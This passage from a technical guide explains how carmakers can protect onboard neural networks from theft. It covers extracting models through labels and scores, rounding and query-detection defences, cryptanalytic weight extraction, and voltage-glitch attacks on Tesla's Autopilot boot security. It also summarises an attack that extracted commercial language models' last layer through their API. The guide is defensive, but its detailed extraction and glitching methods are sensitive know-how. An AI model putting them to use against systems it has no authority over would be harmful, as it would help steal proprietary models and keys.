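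| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

A thief is unlikely to have the maker's own images, so the middle column is the realistic case for traffic signs. There, a copy comes within about 4 points of the original after 45,000 labels. The best copy in the table is more accurate than its target, probably because of pre-training. Some of a copy's quality therefore comes from public resources that the maker doesn't control.

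These results suggest that scores matter most when the thief lacks suitable images. A thief who submits a photograph of a cat to a sign recogniser learns little if the output is just "yield". If the output is 31% yield, 29% priority road and smaller values for the other classes, the same photograph gives the thief 42 independent measurements of how the network responds to shapes and colours. Oliynyk and colleagues list another attack, which used 8 million artificial images and no real ones, and reached 91.2% accuracy with scores and 84.5% with labels. Anyone can photograph traffic signs, so hiding the scores protects a sign recogniser less than it would protect a model that works on data from an unusual sensor.

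### Why imitation works without scores

A classifier can learn from labels alone, without scores. A company building a sign recogniser has people label thousands of photographs "stop" or "yield", then trains the network on them. A thief can get the same kind of labels by feeding photographs to the car. Some will be wrong, but if the car is right 95% of the time, the labels are still good enough to train a useful copy.

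Pre-training reduces the number of labels a thief needs. A network that already recognises edges, colours and common shapes only has to learn which combinations belong to which sign. In tests by Oliynyk and colleagues, a pre-trained copy reached 82.3% accuracy after 1,000 labels, while a smaller network trained from scratch reached 50.4% on the same target.

It is less clear whether a maker can protect its model by training it from scratch. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that Knockoff Nets performed well in a re-test, provided that the target and the copy had both started from pre-trained networks. Oliynyk and colleagues, however, made accurate copies of targets that had started from scratch. Their thief had much better images, which may explain the difference. A carmaker should assume that a thief has good images too,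 so training from scratch is a poor defence for a sign recogniser.

Unlabelled photographs can also replace queries. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, which predicts labels for images the thief never sent to the target and trains the copy on those as well. On a classifier of the same ten-class images, 250 scored queries gave a copy with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 53.4% without the extra images and 95.8% for the target. The experiment used only scores, so it doesn't show what 250 hard labels would achieve, but MixMatch can also train on hard labels.

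A copy trained by imitation learns the target's mistakes poorly. In one test by Oliynyk and colleagues, the copy repeated 98.4% of the target's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. A maker that improves its model's accuracy therefore also tends to make the model easier to copy faithfully.

Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly copied a classifier of clothing photographs using the same images and labels, and the copies agreed with the original on at most 93.7% of test images and on 65% to 74% of adversarial examples. A copy made by imitation is therefore more useful for theft than for predicting how the original will behave on unusual inputs.

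All of these experiments concern image classifiers, as do the 44 earlier papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, so their figures don't transfer directly to the other models in a car. An object detector also returns boxes, whose coordinates remain visible when the maker removes the scores. A thief could shift or partly cover an object and watch the box move, which might reveal more than a change of label. A driving model that outputs a steering angle has no hard label. TaskMaster, the attack on the localisation filter, showed that driving commands can contain enough information to recover hidden parameters.

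A maker can test whether hiding scores protects its own detector. It would train two copies on the same images, one with the detector's scores and one without, and compare their accuracy, their fidelity to the detector, and how well their adversarial examples transfer to it. If the two copies perform about equally well, hiding the scores isn't protecting the detector.

### Rounding and added noise

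A maker that can't drop scores might round them. In the logistic example, scores rounded to two decimals are 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, from which the thief calculates weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. Rounding to one decimal changes these to 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41. The copy gets worse, but its boundary stays close to the original's because the errors affect all three numbers in a similar way.

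Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on logistic models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. The Continental radar message from the earlier inventory encodes class values as whole numbers from 0 to 100, equivalent to two decimals, so a maker can't count that format as much of a defence.

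Rounding also creates steps that a thief can search for. Suppose the car rounds the score to the nearest 10% and the thief slowly increases x₁ while x₂ stays at zero. The displayed score changes from 60% to 70% at x₁ = 0.0595, where the true score must be 65%. It changes from 70% to 80% at x₁ = 0.2993, where the true score must be 75%. The logits for 65% and 75% are 0.619 and 1.099, so

weight = (1.099 − 0.619) / (0.2993 − 0.0595) = 2.0

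which is the original weight, including its scale. A hard label has only one step, at 50%, and that is why it hides the scale. A second step at a known score brings the scale back, whether it comes from a rounded number, a "low confidence" warning or an upload that starts below a fixed threshold.

Adding random noise to the scores has a similar flaw if the noise changes each time. The thief can send the same image repeatedly and average the scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of 100 scores is typically off by only half a point. The maker can instead calculate the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same error. The thief might then average over slightly shifted versions of the image, although this takes more work and gives a less exact result.

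Noise that leaves the winning class unchanged can't protect against a thief who uses only labels. To hinder that thief, the maker would have to change some of the labels. Oliynyk and colleagues tried two defences that altered about 1% of labels, and in most cases the copies lost no more than 1% of their performance. At 30 frames a second, a 1% change would mean 1,080 deliberately altered labels per hour. Most of them might not affect a car that combines several frames before it reacts, but it is hard to justify adding any error to a safety function for so little protection.

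Both measures do stop some attacks. Jagielski and colleagues also developed an attack that calculates the weights of a small two-layer network almost exactly. It requires logits at full 64-bit precision, and they acknowledge that perturbing the scores or returning only labels breaks it. Whether other methods can obtain an exact copy from labels alone is a separate question. Against imitation, rounding and noise make sense mainly on channels that outsiders can read, while the fusion unit still needs accurate scores.

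### Query limits and detection

A limit on queries is hard to apply to a network that has to process every frame. With a car's computer on a workbench and images fed directly into its camera input, 30 frames a second for one day produces

30 × 86,400 = 2,592,000 answers

The table compares this with the number of queries in some of the experiments above. It also includes two slower cases: a thief who shows the camera a new picture every five seconds and reads the dashboard, and a diagnostic port that releases one answer per minute.

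| Queries | What they achieved with hard labels | 30 per second | One every 5 seconds | One per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 71% accuracy with similar images | 33 seconds | 1.4 hours | 17 hours |
| 45,000 | 89% accuracy with similar images | 25 minutes | 2.6 days | 31 days |
| 110,800 | 76% success for targeted attacks on a sign recogniser | 62 minutes | 6.4 days | 77 days |
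| 8,000,000 | 85% accuracy without any real images | 3.1 days | 1.3 years | 15 years |

These times assume that the thief has enough different images and can read every answer. A day of ordinary driving would be less useful, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Reading answers from the dashboard may also be slow, because the cars Wang and colleagues examined showed a new speed limit only when the car passed the sign.

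A limit on a single channel is more practical than one on the whole network. If a workshop tool needs the recogniser's output only to confirm that the camera works, one output per minute is enough. At that rate, a 45,000-query attack through the port would take a month, and an attack with millions of artificial images would be impractical. The limit won't affect a thief who reads the same outputs from an internal cable.

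Detection looks for suspicious patterns in the queries. Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, compares each new image with the most similar earlier image to which the model gave the same label, and records the distance between them (how much they differ). In normal use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attack that makes new images by altering old ones in fixed steps produces clusters of similar distances. After at least 100 queries, PRADA tests how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit falls below a threshold.

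In tests by Juuti and colleagues on the traffic-sign recogniser, a cautious threshold caused no false alarms and caught three of four attacks, two within 550 queries and the third after 5,020. It missed the attack whose adversarial examples transferred best. A more sensitive threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms on a sequence of photographs that simulated a car approaching road signs. Successive pictures of the same sign are very similar, while pictures of different signs are not, so the distances between them no longer form a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues concluded that the detector may not be reliable in every setting.

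A thief who knows about the detector can hide the attack among harmless-looking queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten extra queries for each one the attack uses. The attack that transferred best uses 6,680 queries and would need 19,986 more to hide them, for a total of 26,666. On a workbench, that takes 15 minutes instead of four. Juuti and colleagues also found that suitable extra queries are hard to construct, so a detector would still stop some less capable thieves.

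Other attacks don't need this disguise. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a detector should find nothing to flag when a thief sends ordinary photographs of traffic signs, because legitimate users send the same kind of image. Jagielski and colleagues note that attackers who choose all their images in advance also bypass detectors that analyse query patterns. In a car, detection might at best provide evidence of a clumsy attack.

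### Set the level before the car ships

In March 2024, a team that included Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Florian Tramèr forced providers of language models to reconsider their outputs by showing how to extract the last layer of commercial models through their public interfaces. That layer turns a list of internal numbers into one logit for each word or word fragment the model can produce. In OpenAI's babbage model, the list had 2,048 entries and the vocabulary had tens of thousands, so every set of logits was a mixture of only 2,048 underlying patterns. By collecting more than 2,048 sets, the team could count the patterns and calculate the layer, up to changes that don't affect the output.

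The interface returned scores for only a few of the most likely words, which should have prevented this, but it also let customers raise the logit of any word. By raising different words in turn, the team brought each into the visible list and reconstructed the hidden scores. Extracting the last layers of babbage and a smaller model cost less than $20. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team determined the length of the internal list and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost under $2,000. After the team told the companies about the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in this way.

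The same calculation would reveal less about a sign recogniser. The one that Juuti and colleagues attacked had a last layer with 100 inputs and 43 outputs, so counting patterns in the outputs could find at most 43. The way the two features combined still matters for cars. Suppose the diagnostic port gives only the top score, but a workshop setting lets a technician switch off individual classes for testing. An owner could switch off the winning class, read the runner-up's score and repeat this until they had all the scores. The maker should check such settings together with the outputs they affect.

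A carmaker would also find it harder to make a correction like OpenAI's, because owners can decline the update or buy a used computer with the old software. Independent workshops may have come to rely on the field the maker wants to remove. Adding a score later, when someone shows a need for it, is much easier than withdrawing it from cars already on the road.

Channels that outsiders can read should start with a hard label or no output. For internal channels, the maker can start with all scores and reduce the detail one level at a time, repeating its driving tests at each level and stopping before performance suffers. A planner may need only the top three classes, or only the probability of a pedestrian. If the fusion unit needs all 43 scores, the maker should assume that an owner who reads that cable can use the scores to copy the model, however little the dashboard shows.

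## Check whether bare labels still allow an exact copy

A functionally equivalent copy would repeat the original model's mistakes, which a substitute trained on hard labels learns poorly. Cryptographers have tried to obtain such a copy by calculating the weights from the model's outputs, much as they would calculate a cipher's secret key from messages they chose.

Until 2024, methods for copying a neural network exactly needed its logits, and the researchers who developed several of these methods regarded returning only labels as a defence. Since then, researchers have calculated weights from labels alone, but only for small networks, and they disagree about whether the method would work on deep ones.

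### Where a neuron switches

Because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, a neuron that uses it is active for some inputs and inactive for others. An input at which the neuron switches, because the sum inside the function is exactly zero, is a critical point. Take a neuron with two inputs:

output = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12)

Its critical points form the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12. With three inputs, they would form a plane. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the critical points of a first-layer neuron form a flat surface with 3,071 dimensions.

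Suppose a thief who doesn't know the weights finds two critical points, (4, 0) and (0, 3). The sum must be zero at both, so

4w₁ + b = 0 and 3w₂ + b = 0

which means that w₁, w₂ and b are in the ratio 3 : 4 : −12. The thief can't tell whether the values are 3, 4 and −12 or 6, 8 and −24, but this doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for any positive factor. Researchers call the weights up to an unknown factor the neuron's signature.

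A negative factor does matter, because it keeps the same critical line but switches the side on which the neuron is active. The reversed neuron max(0, −3x₁ − 4x₂ + 12) outputs 0 at (4, 3), where the original outputs 12, and outputs 12 at (0, 0), where the original outputs 0. Critical points don't show which side is active, so the thief has to find the sign in a separate step. Trying every combination of signs quickly becomes impossible, since ten neurons have 1,024 combinations and 256 neurons have about 10⁷⁷.

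Deeper layers are even harder to recover. A second-layer neuron's critical points form a flat surface in the space of first-layer outputs, but in the space of input images that surface bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches. The thief therefore recovers the whole first layer, calculates its output for each query, and then treats the second layer as if it were the first. Any error in one layer carries over to the layers after it.

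### What the logits gave away

To see how an attacker finds critical points, suppose that a small network contains the neuron above, and that its logit for "stop" minus its logit for "yield" is

difference = x₂ − 1.5 + 0.25 × max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12)

The network outputs "stop" when the difference is positive. An attacker who sees the logits can hold x₂ at zero and slowly increase x₁. The difference stays at −1.5 until x₁ reaches 4, then rises by 0.75 per unit. This change of slope reveals the critical point (4, 0). Holding x₁ at zero and increasing x₂ reveals another at (0, 3), where the slope changes from 1 to 2.

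An attacker who sees only labels would miss both points, because the label is "yield" on both sides of (4, 0) and "stop" on both sides of (0, 3). The label does change at (6, 0) and (0, 1.5), but the neuron doesn't switch there.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) review earlier attacks that used logits. A method from 2020 recovered signatures efficiently but usually needed exponential time to find the signs, so each extra neuron could double the work. A later method found the signs in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Its inventors applied it to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million parameters. Both methods assumed logits with 64-bit precision.

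With labels alone, the attacker can study the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label changes. In the small network above, the boundary follows x₂ = 1.5 while the neuron is inactive and x₂ = 2.25 − 0.375x₁ while it is active. The two pieces meet at (2, 1.5), which is a critical point because 3 × 2 + 4 × 1.5 = 12. An attacker can find this bend by tracing the boundary with bisection, without seeing any scores. Carlini and colleagues call this bend a dual point because it lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's critical surface.

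With two inputs, a second bend from the same neuron gives the attacker the whole critical line. With three inputs, each bend is a line, and the critical plane could be at any angle around it, like a door on its hinges. A second bend fixes the angle. The same principle applies with 3,072 inputs. The attacker doesn't know in advance which bends belong to the same neuron but can test pairs of them, since bends from different neurons almost never fit on one flat surface.

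To find the sign, the attacker starts at a bend and follows the boundary in both directions until it bends again. On the neuron's active side, its output adds to the changes in later layers, so another neuron tends to switch sooner. The effect is weak, so the attacker has to take a majority vote over many bends. If the boundary bends sooner on the active side in 65% of the comparisons, about 100 comparisons are enough for 99% confidence. At 55%, the attacker needs about 1,000.

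### From four neurons to 832

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), the first team to extract a neural network's weights from labels, used a different and much slower method. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, they report extracting about 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core. However, one of these networks had 25,120 inputs but only four hidden neurons and one output, so nearly all its parameters were connections from the inputs to those neurons. It was also untrained, with random weights. The networks they trained on real images had two hidden neurons and distinguished only two classes, such as aeroplanes and cars.

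Their method collects points on the decision boundary and measures the boundary's direction at each. It then has to guess which neurons were active at which points, so it tries the possible combinations and discards the models that contradict the data. With n hidden neurons in k layers, the amount of computation is roughly proportional to

n × 2^(n² + n + k)

This is about 8 million for four neurons in one layer and about 3 × 10³⁴ for ten, which is more than any computer could handle.

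Extracting the four-neuron network took between 90 and 107 million queries. At 30 frames a second, a car's computer would take 41 days to process 107 million queries. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network calculates with 64-bit precision. Small errors in locating the boundary cause much larger errors in the extracted weights. On another network with four hidden neurons, locating the boundary to within 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻¹² reduced the largest error in the weights from 0.0007 to 0.000005.

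The attack that uses bends, which Carlini and colleagues presented at Eurocrypt 2025, was a big step forward. Their target had 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers, ten output classes and 935,370 parameters. It was only 52% accurate on images that the best models classify almost perfectly. Using 64-bit arithmetic, they recovered most weights to at least 18 bits, or about one part in 260,000, and found all 832 signs. On a machine with 256 processor cores, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours.

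However, this experiment used more than labels. To save time, Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's direction from the network's known weights. They excluded the time needed to sort bends by neuron from the running time, although a simple version of that step would have taken weeks. They also assumed at each layer that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They call the result a proof of concept and leave a complete attack to future work.

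They don't give a total number of queries, but their description allows a rough estimate. Measuring the boundary's direction takes a separate search for all but one of the 3,072 inputs, on both sides of the bend. If each search takes 40 halvings, one bend costs

2 × 3,071 × 40 ≈ 246,000 queries

The deeper layers can require millions of bends. One million would take about 260 years at 30 frames a second, or 2.6 years with a hundred car computers working in parallel. "Polynomial" describes how the work grows with the size of the network, and the total can still be far too much for a thief.

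### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute even the claim about growth. The attack needs bends from every neuron that affects the output, and some neurons hardly ever produce one. If x always lies between −5 and 5, a neuron that computes max(0, x + 1000) is always active, and one that computes max(0, x − 1000) is always inactive. Ito and colleagues call the first persistent and the second dead. The attacker can ignore a dead neuron because it contributes nothing to the output, but a persistent neuron passes x + 1000 to the next layer, and an attacker who leaves it out will get that layer wrong.

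Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Among the neurons in each layer that were most rarely active or most rarely inactive, the probability of the rarer state fell exponentially with depth. In a test of the tenth layer, the attack found bends for each neuron in proportion to how often the neuron switched. If a neuron is inactive for one input in a million, two random inputs fall on different sides of its critical surface only about twice in a million tries.

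They also tested what happens when an attacker misses a single persistent neuron. They left one in the ninth layer unrecovered and tried to recover the tenth layer. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first but later made little difference. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't change the target's width.

The attack runs in polynomial time if bends from every neuron turn up reasonably often. The dispute is over this assumption, which did not hold in these deep networks. The evidence from Ito and colleagues is stronger on this point because they measured trained networks with 20 layers, while Carlini and colleagues had tested one with four hidden layers.

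But depth doesn't necessarily make a network safe. Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy, cross-layer extraction, which works out a persistent neuron's effect from bends that belong to the next layer. The copy may have different weights, but it should give the same answers as the original as long as the persistent neurons stay active, which they almost always do.

### Two papers from September 2026

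Following the boundary from bend to bend is difficult with labels alone because small measurement errors look like bends. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) avoid this step in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* by finding the signs from data the attacker has already collected.

In the small network above, the direction perpendicular to the boundary is (0, 1) on the neuron's inactive side and (0.75, 2) on its active side. The active direction equals (0, 1) plus 0.25 × (3, 4), so it contains the neuron's own weights. The cosine of the angle between the perpendicular direction and the signature (3, 4) measures how well the two line up. It is 0.96 on the active side and 0.80 on the inactive side. At another bend, the neuron might contribute to "yield" and lower the cosine instead. Over many bends, the cosine therefore varies more on the active side, so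 the attacker can tell which side is active. Deeper layers need corrections because the earlier layers distort the angles.

With 50 bends per neuron, this method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth hidden layers of a trained network, each 128 neurons wide. Ito and colleagues then extracted several smaller networks using only labels throughout. These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and roughly 14,000 parameters, and were trained to recognise digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't show how often the models would agree on photographs. The attack still assumes high-precision arithmetic, unrestricted inputs and a known architecture.

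According to Ito and colleagues, an updated version of Carlini and colleagues' paper also includes a complete attack that uses only labels, but the attack targets an artificially constructed, untrained network.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover the architecture together with the weights. Their attack guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. When the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in one zero for each surplus neuron. For example, if a layer has 16 neurons and the attacker guesses 20, the weights end in four zeros.

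The method worked on a range of fully connected ReLU networks, but it needs the raw outputs, so it doesn't work on a car that reveals only labels. Shen and colleagues mention that Carlini's team suggested a similar approach for labels, which counts a layer's neurons by sorting the bends into groups. In any case, a secret architecture is a weak defence, because the maker may have started from a published design.

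### Compare the car's network with the ones researchers have extracted

A designer can judge the risk by comparing the car's own network with the networks these attacks target. The table makes this comparison for a typical camera network, though details vary between makers.

| Property | Networks attacked with labels | Typical camera network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer type | Fully connected | Mostly convolutional |
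| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU, or a smooth function such as SiLU |
| Hidden layers | 4 or 6 in the largest tests | Often dozens |
| Hidden neurons | 96 with labels alone, 832 with shortcuts | Often hundreds of thousands |
| Arithmetic | High precision, usually 64-bit | Often 8-bit whole numbers |
| Input values | Any number | Pixels with a limited number of levels, often 256 |

A convolutional layer that slides 16 windows, each 3 by 3, across a 32 by 32 colour image computes 16,384 values, and the attacks above would treat each one as a separate neuron. But each window has only 28 parameters, including the bias, and uses the same ones at every position. An attack designed for convolutional layers might exploit this repetition, so the large number of neurons isn't a reliable defence. A smooth activation function is a better obstacle to these attacks, because it has no sharp switching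 point and so causes no sharp bends.

Precision is probably the biggest obstacle. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, the smallest possible change is about 0.004. Chen and colleagues located the boundary to within 10⁻¹² or better, about four billion times finer. A thief who bypasses the camera might be able to submit finer values, but 8-bit arithmetic inside the network would turn its smooth boundary into a staircase, and every step could look like a bend. Rounding also has a drawback for the maker, because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. A thief who gets around this problem could recover the weight exactly without measuring it very accurately.

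A small network elsewhere in the car may be at greater risk. For example, a fully connected ReLU network might take 20 sensor values and judge whether the road is slippery. By the same estimate as before, measuring each bend would take about 1,500 queries instead of 246,000. At 100 queries a second, a thief could measure 1,000 bends in a little over four hours. If such a network uses floating-point arithmetic and accepts finely graded inputs, the maker should assume that withholding its scores won't prevent an exact copy. Chen et al. and Ito et al. have published their code, so the maker can try the attacks on its own model.

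For a deep camera network, these attacks are currently a minor threat compared with substitute models and physical access. But the methods are improving quickly. The largest network researchers had fully extracted from labels alone grew from four hidden neurons in 2024 to 96 in 2026. Because a car sold today may still be on the road in 2040, the maker should repeat the comparison for every new generation of hardware, and sooner if someone extracts a convolutional or 8-bit network from its labels.

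## Protect the stored model from someone who owns the vehicle

The model file usually contains the architecture as well as the weights, and it is small. A sign recogniser with 25 million 8-bit weights takes up about 25 megabytes, so an owner who can read the file can copy it in seconds. The maker therefore has to keep the file unreadable from when it leaves the company's server until the chip uses it.

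| Where the weights are | Can the owner read them? | Usual protection | How the protection fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update file on its way to the car | Yes, if the file is unencrypted | Encryption of the file | A thief extracts the key from a car |
| Storage chip | Yes, with a chip reader, unless the data is encrypted | Encryption at rest | The processor decrypts the data for the thief's own software |
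| Processor during start-up | Not yet, but the decryption keys become available | Secure boot | A signed program contains a mistake, or the processor skips a check |
| Working memory | Yes, for anyone who controls the operating system or taps the memory | Memory encryption, or memory that only the AI accelerator can read | A thief takes over the software that holds the keys, or learns them from encrypted memory traffic |

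Developers of phone apps often neglect these protections. In a 2021 study, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues analysed 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% left their models unprotected in the app package, which anyone can download. The researchers also extracted the models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, using simple methods that examine an app while it runs.

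A carmaker is in a better position than an app developer because it chooses the processor and can have keys built in. A thief also needs a car, or at least its computer. But the car, like a phone, has to decrypt the model before using it.

### How encryption at rest depends on secure boot

Encryption at rest means the storage chip holds only encrypted data, so a thief who removes and reads the chip gets nothing useful without the key. Guessing a 128-bit key is impractical because trying every possibility at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

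The car, however, has to decrypt the file at every start without asking its owner for a password, so the key has to be somewhere in the car. If the key is in an ordinary file next to the model, encryption delays a thief by a few minutes. A better design stores a secret in the processor itself, for example in fuses that the factory sets once, and the processor calculates the key from that secret.

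Even then, the processor decrypts the file for whatever software it is running. Secure boot is meant to ensure that this software is the maker's. Before shipping a program, the maker calculates a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the company. The boot ROM, a small program in the processor's permanent memory, checks the signature on the next program and runs that program only if the signature is valid. That program then checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.

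Changing a single bit of a program changes its hash, and a thief can't sign the new hash without the private key. But secure boot doesn't hide data by itself, and encryption at rest doesn't distinguish the maker's software from a thief's. If secure boot fails, the thief's program can request the decrypted file from the processor.

An attacker can get around secure boot by exploiting a mistake in a program the maker has signed. In September 2026, Kaiser's *Security Advisory* described such a mistake in Nvidia's Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor, computers used in robots, drones and other autonomous machines. Someone with physical access could make a start-up script run their own commands and then read the key that encrypts the disk. Secure boot did not prevent this because the script was Nvidia's own and had a valid signature.

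Nvidia confirmed the flaw and had fixed three of the four affected software branches by the time Kaiser, of the security company ONEKEY, published the advisory. He considers Nvidia's design for disk encryption sound, and the mistake was in one script. A carmaker can fix this kind of mistake with an update unless the affected program is in the boot ROM. Kaiser also warns manufacturers against leaving a default key in place, because an attacker could then replace protected start-up settings.

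The other way is fault injection. A processor works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltages, and a very short drop can make it skip an instruction or calculate a wrong result. The signature check ends in a decision to continue or stop, and a fault at that moment can turn a "stop" into a "continue", so the attacker doesn't have to break the encryption or forge a signature.

### The attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer

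Three doctoral students at TU Berlin, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, used fault injection to attack the computer that runs Tesla's driver-assistance networks, and presented the attack at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2023. They attacked Hardware 3, which Tesla introduced in 2019, and bought the board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Their tools cost about 600 euros, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*, a repost of an article from the German magazine Stern.

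That figure excludes labour. The students needed several months to get the voltage drop right, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* on the attack. Keysight, which sells test equipment, adds that a professional laboratory with commercial tools could easily repeat the work. Either way, the cost would probably be trivial to a competitor compared with that of developing a driving system.

A security processor on Tesla's chip checks the software at start-up. The Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) describes how students disturbed its power supply to make it accept a less restricted version of the operating system, which gave them full control. According to the talk's abstract, they could then extract arbitrary code and user data, as well as the unique key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. They also recovered a deleted video of the previous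 driver and found a hidden mode that lets the car drive without the driver's hands on the wheel.

The evidence from 2023 about the neural networks is weaker. The abstract mentions them as something Tesla's security protects from competitors, but it lists only code, user data and keys as what the students extracted. Keysight notes that encryption kept part of the data out of reach. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot*, the students told Der Spiegel that competitors could use the information to replicate a significant part of an autopilot system. This prediction seems plausible for someone with the code, but nobody demonstrated a working copy.

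The attack requires removing the computer from the car and working on it in a laboratory, so it poses little danger to other people's parked Teslas. But a thief who wants the model can use their own car, and can destroy several boards while practising. Tesla had not publicly responded when Halfacree (2024) reported on the talk in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*.

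Press reports sometimes confuse this attack with one that the same group presented a few months earlier. In the earlier attack, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) targeted the infotainment computer, which has an AMD processor and runs the screen and media functions. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* describes extracting a different key, which identifies the car in Tesla's service network, and decrypting storage that contained the owner's phonebook and calendar. According to Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*, the researchers said the attack might also unlock paid features such as Full Self-Driving. Unlocking a feature does not copy the networks behind it, so the earlier attack is not evidence of model theft.

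### How Tesla's newer computer handles the weights

In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues later repeated the attack on Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. They had to remove more components from the board, but found no new measures against fault injection. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. A script can repeat the attempts automatically, so the low success rate matters less than it would for a person working by hand. Hardware 4 was already in cars before the December 2023 talk, so its design can't show how Tesla reacted to the talk.

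The slides from this later work give the clearest public account of how a carmaker protects its weights. Autopilot computers before Hardware 3 used unencrypted storage. Hardware 3 and 4 encrypt the storage, and the newer computer's weights have a second layer of encryption with its own key, the weight encryption key. The protection works in four steps:

1. The car downloads the encrypted weights from Tesla's servers and asks for the weight encryption key.
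2. Tesla sends that key in a signed message, encrypted so that only this car's computer can open it.
3. A safety processor in the car checks the signature, decrypts the key, encrypts it again with a key specific to the chip and stores the result.
4. When the car needs the network, the computer loads the encrypted weights into protected memory and decrypts them there. The decrypted weights never leave the protected memory of the neural-network accelerator.

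This design addresses every row of the table at the start of this section. A thief who intercepts the download, reads the storage chip or takes over the main operating system finds encrypted weights. The weakness is in the third step, when the weight encryption key is briefly unencrypted in the safety processor's memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things an attacker can extract, and conclude that fault injection threatens Tesla's software and "especially weights". A thief with the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer, without needing the protected memory.

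Two other secrets on the same chip, its root key and the key derived from it for encryption and authentication, seem not to have been extracted. This is probably because the chip loads them directly into key slots, registers that the encryption hardware can use but software can't read. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend key slots wherever possible, and their results support the advice, since the keys they could extract were the ones that entered ordinary memory.

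Key slots stop an attacker from copying a key, but an attacker whose software has taken over the right processor may still be able to make the hardware decrypt data with it. The designer should therefore restrict what each key can be used for. For instance, the hardware could allow the weight encryption key to decrypt data only into the accelerator's own memory, where the attacker's software can't read the result.

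### One key per car or one for the fleet

A carmaker has to decide how many cars share a key. Suppose it sends a 100-megabyte network to a million cars. If it encrypts the file separately for each car, it has to prepare 100 terabytes of data for every update. If it instead encrypts the file once and sends each car an individually encrypted 32-byte key, it has to prepare only the 100-megabyte file and 32 megabytes of keys. But a thief who extracts the key from one car can then decrypt the file sent to all of them.

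Using a separate key for each car would limit the damage from a theft, but it wouldn't keep the model secret from a thief who breaks into their own car, because every car decrypts the same network. If all cars shared a key, a thief could publish its 32 bytes and let anyone decrypt the update file without touching any hardware. With separate keys, the thief would have to distribute the weights instead, and a key from one car wouldn't open the storage chip of another.

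Giving each car its own key also lets the maker cut off a single car. The key that the Berlin team extracted from Hardware 3 authenticates the computer to Tesla's servers, so a thief might use it to pose as that car and request newer networks. The maker can block that car's key as soon as it notices the misuse, which it couldn't do if a million customers shared the key. It should also change the shared file key with every release, so that an old key can't decrypt new weights.

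Keys can be shared more widely than the carmaker realises. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes a feature of Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip that protects a manufacturer's secrets while an untrusted factory programs them into the chip. The X2's boot ROM contains 63 keys for this purpose, which nobody can change after production. Nvidia can assign one to each manufacturer. A carmaker that buys such a chip should therefore ask its supplier which keys are the same in every unit, including units in other companies' products.

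### The Tegra X2 and what chipmakers changed

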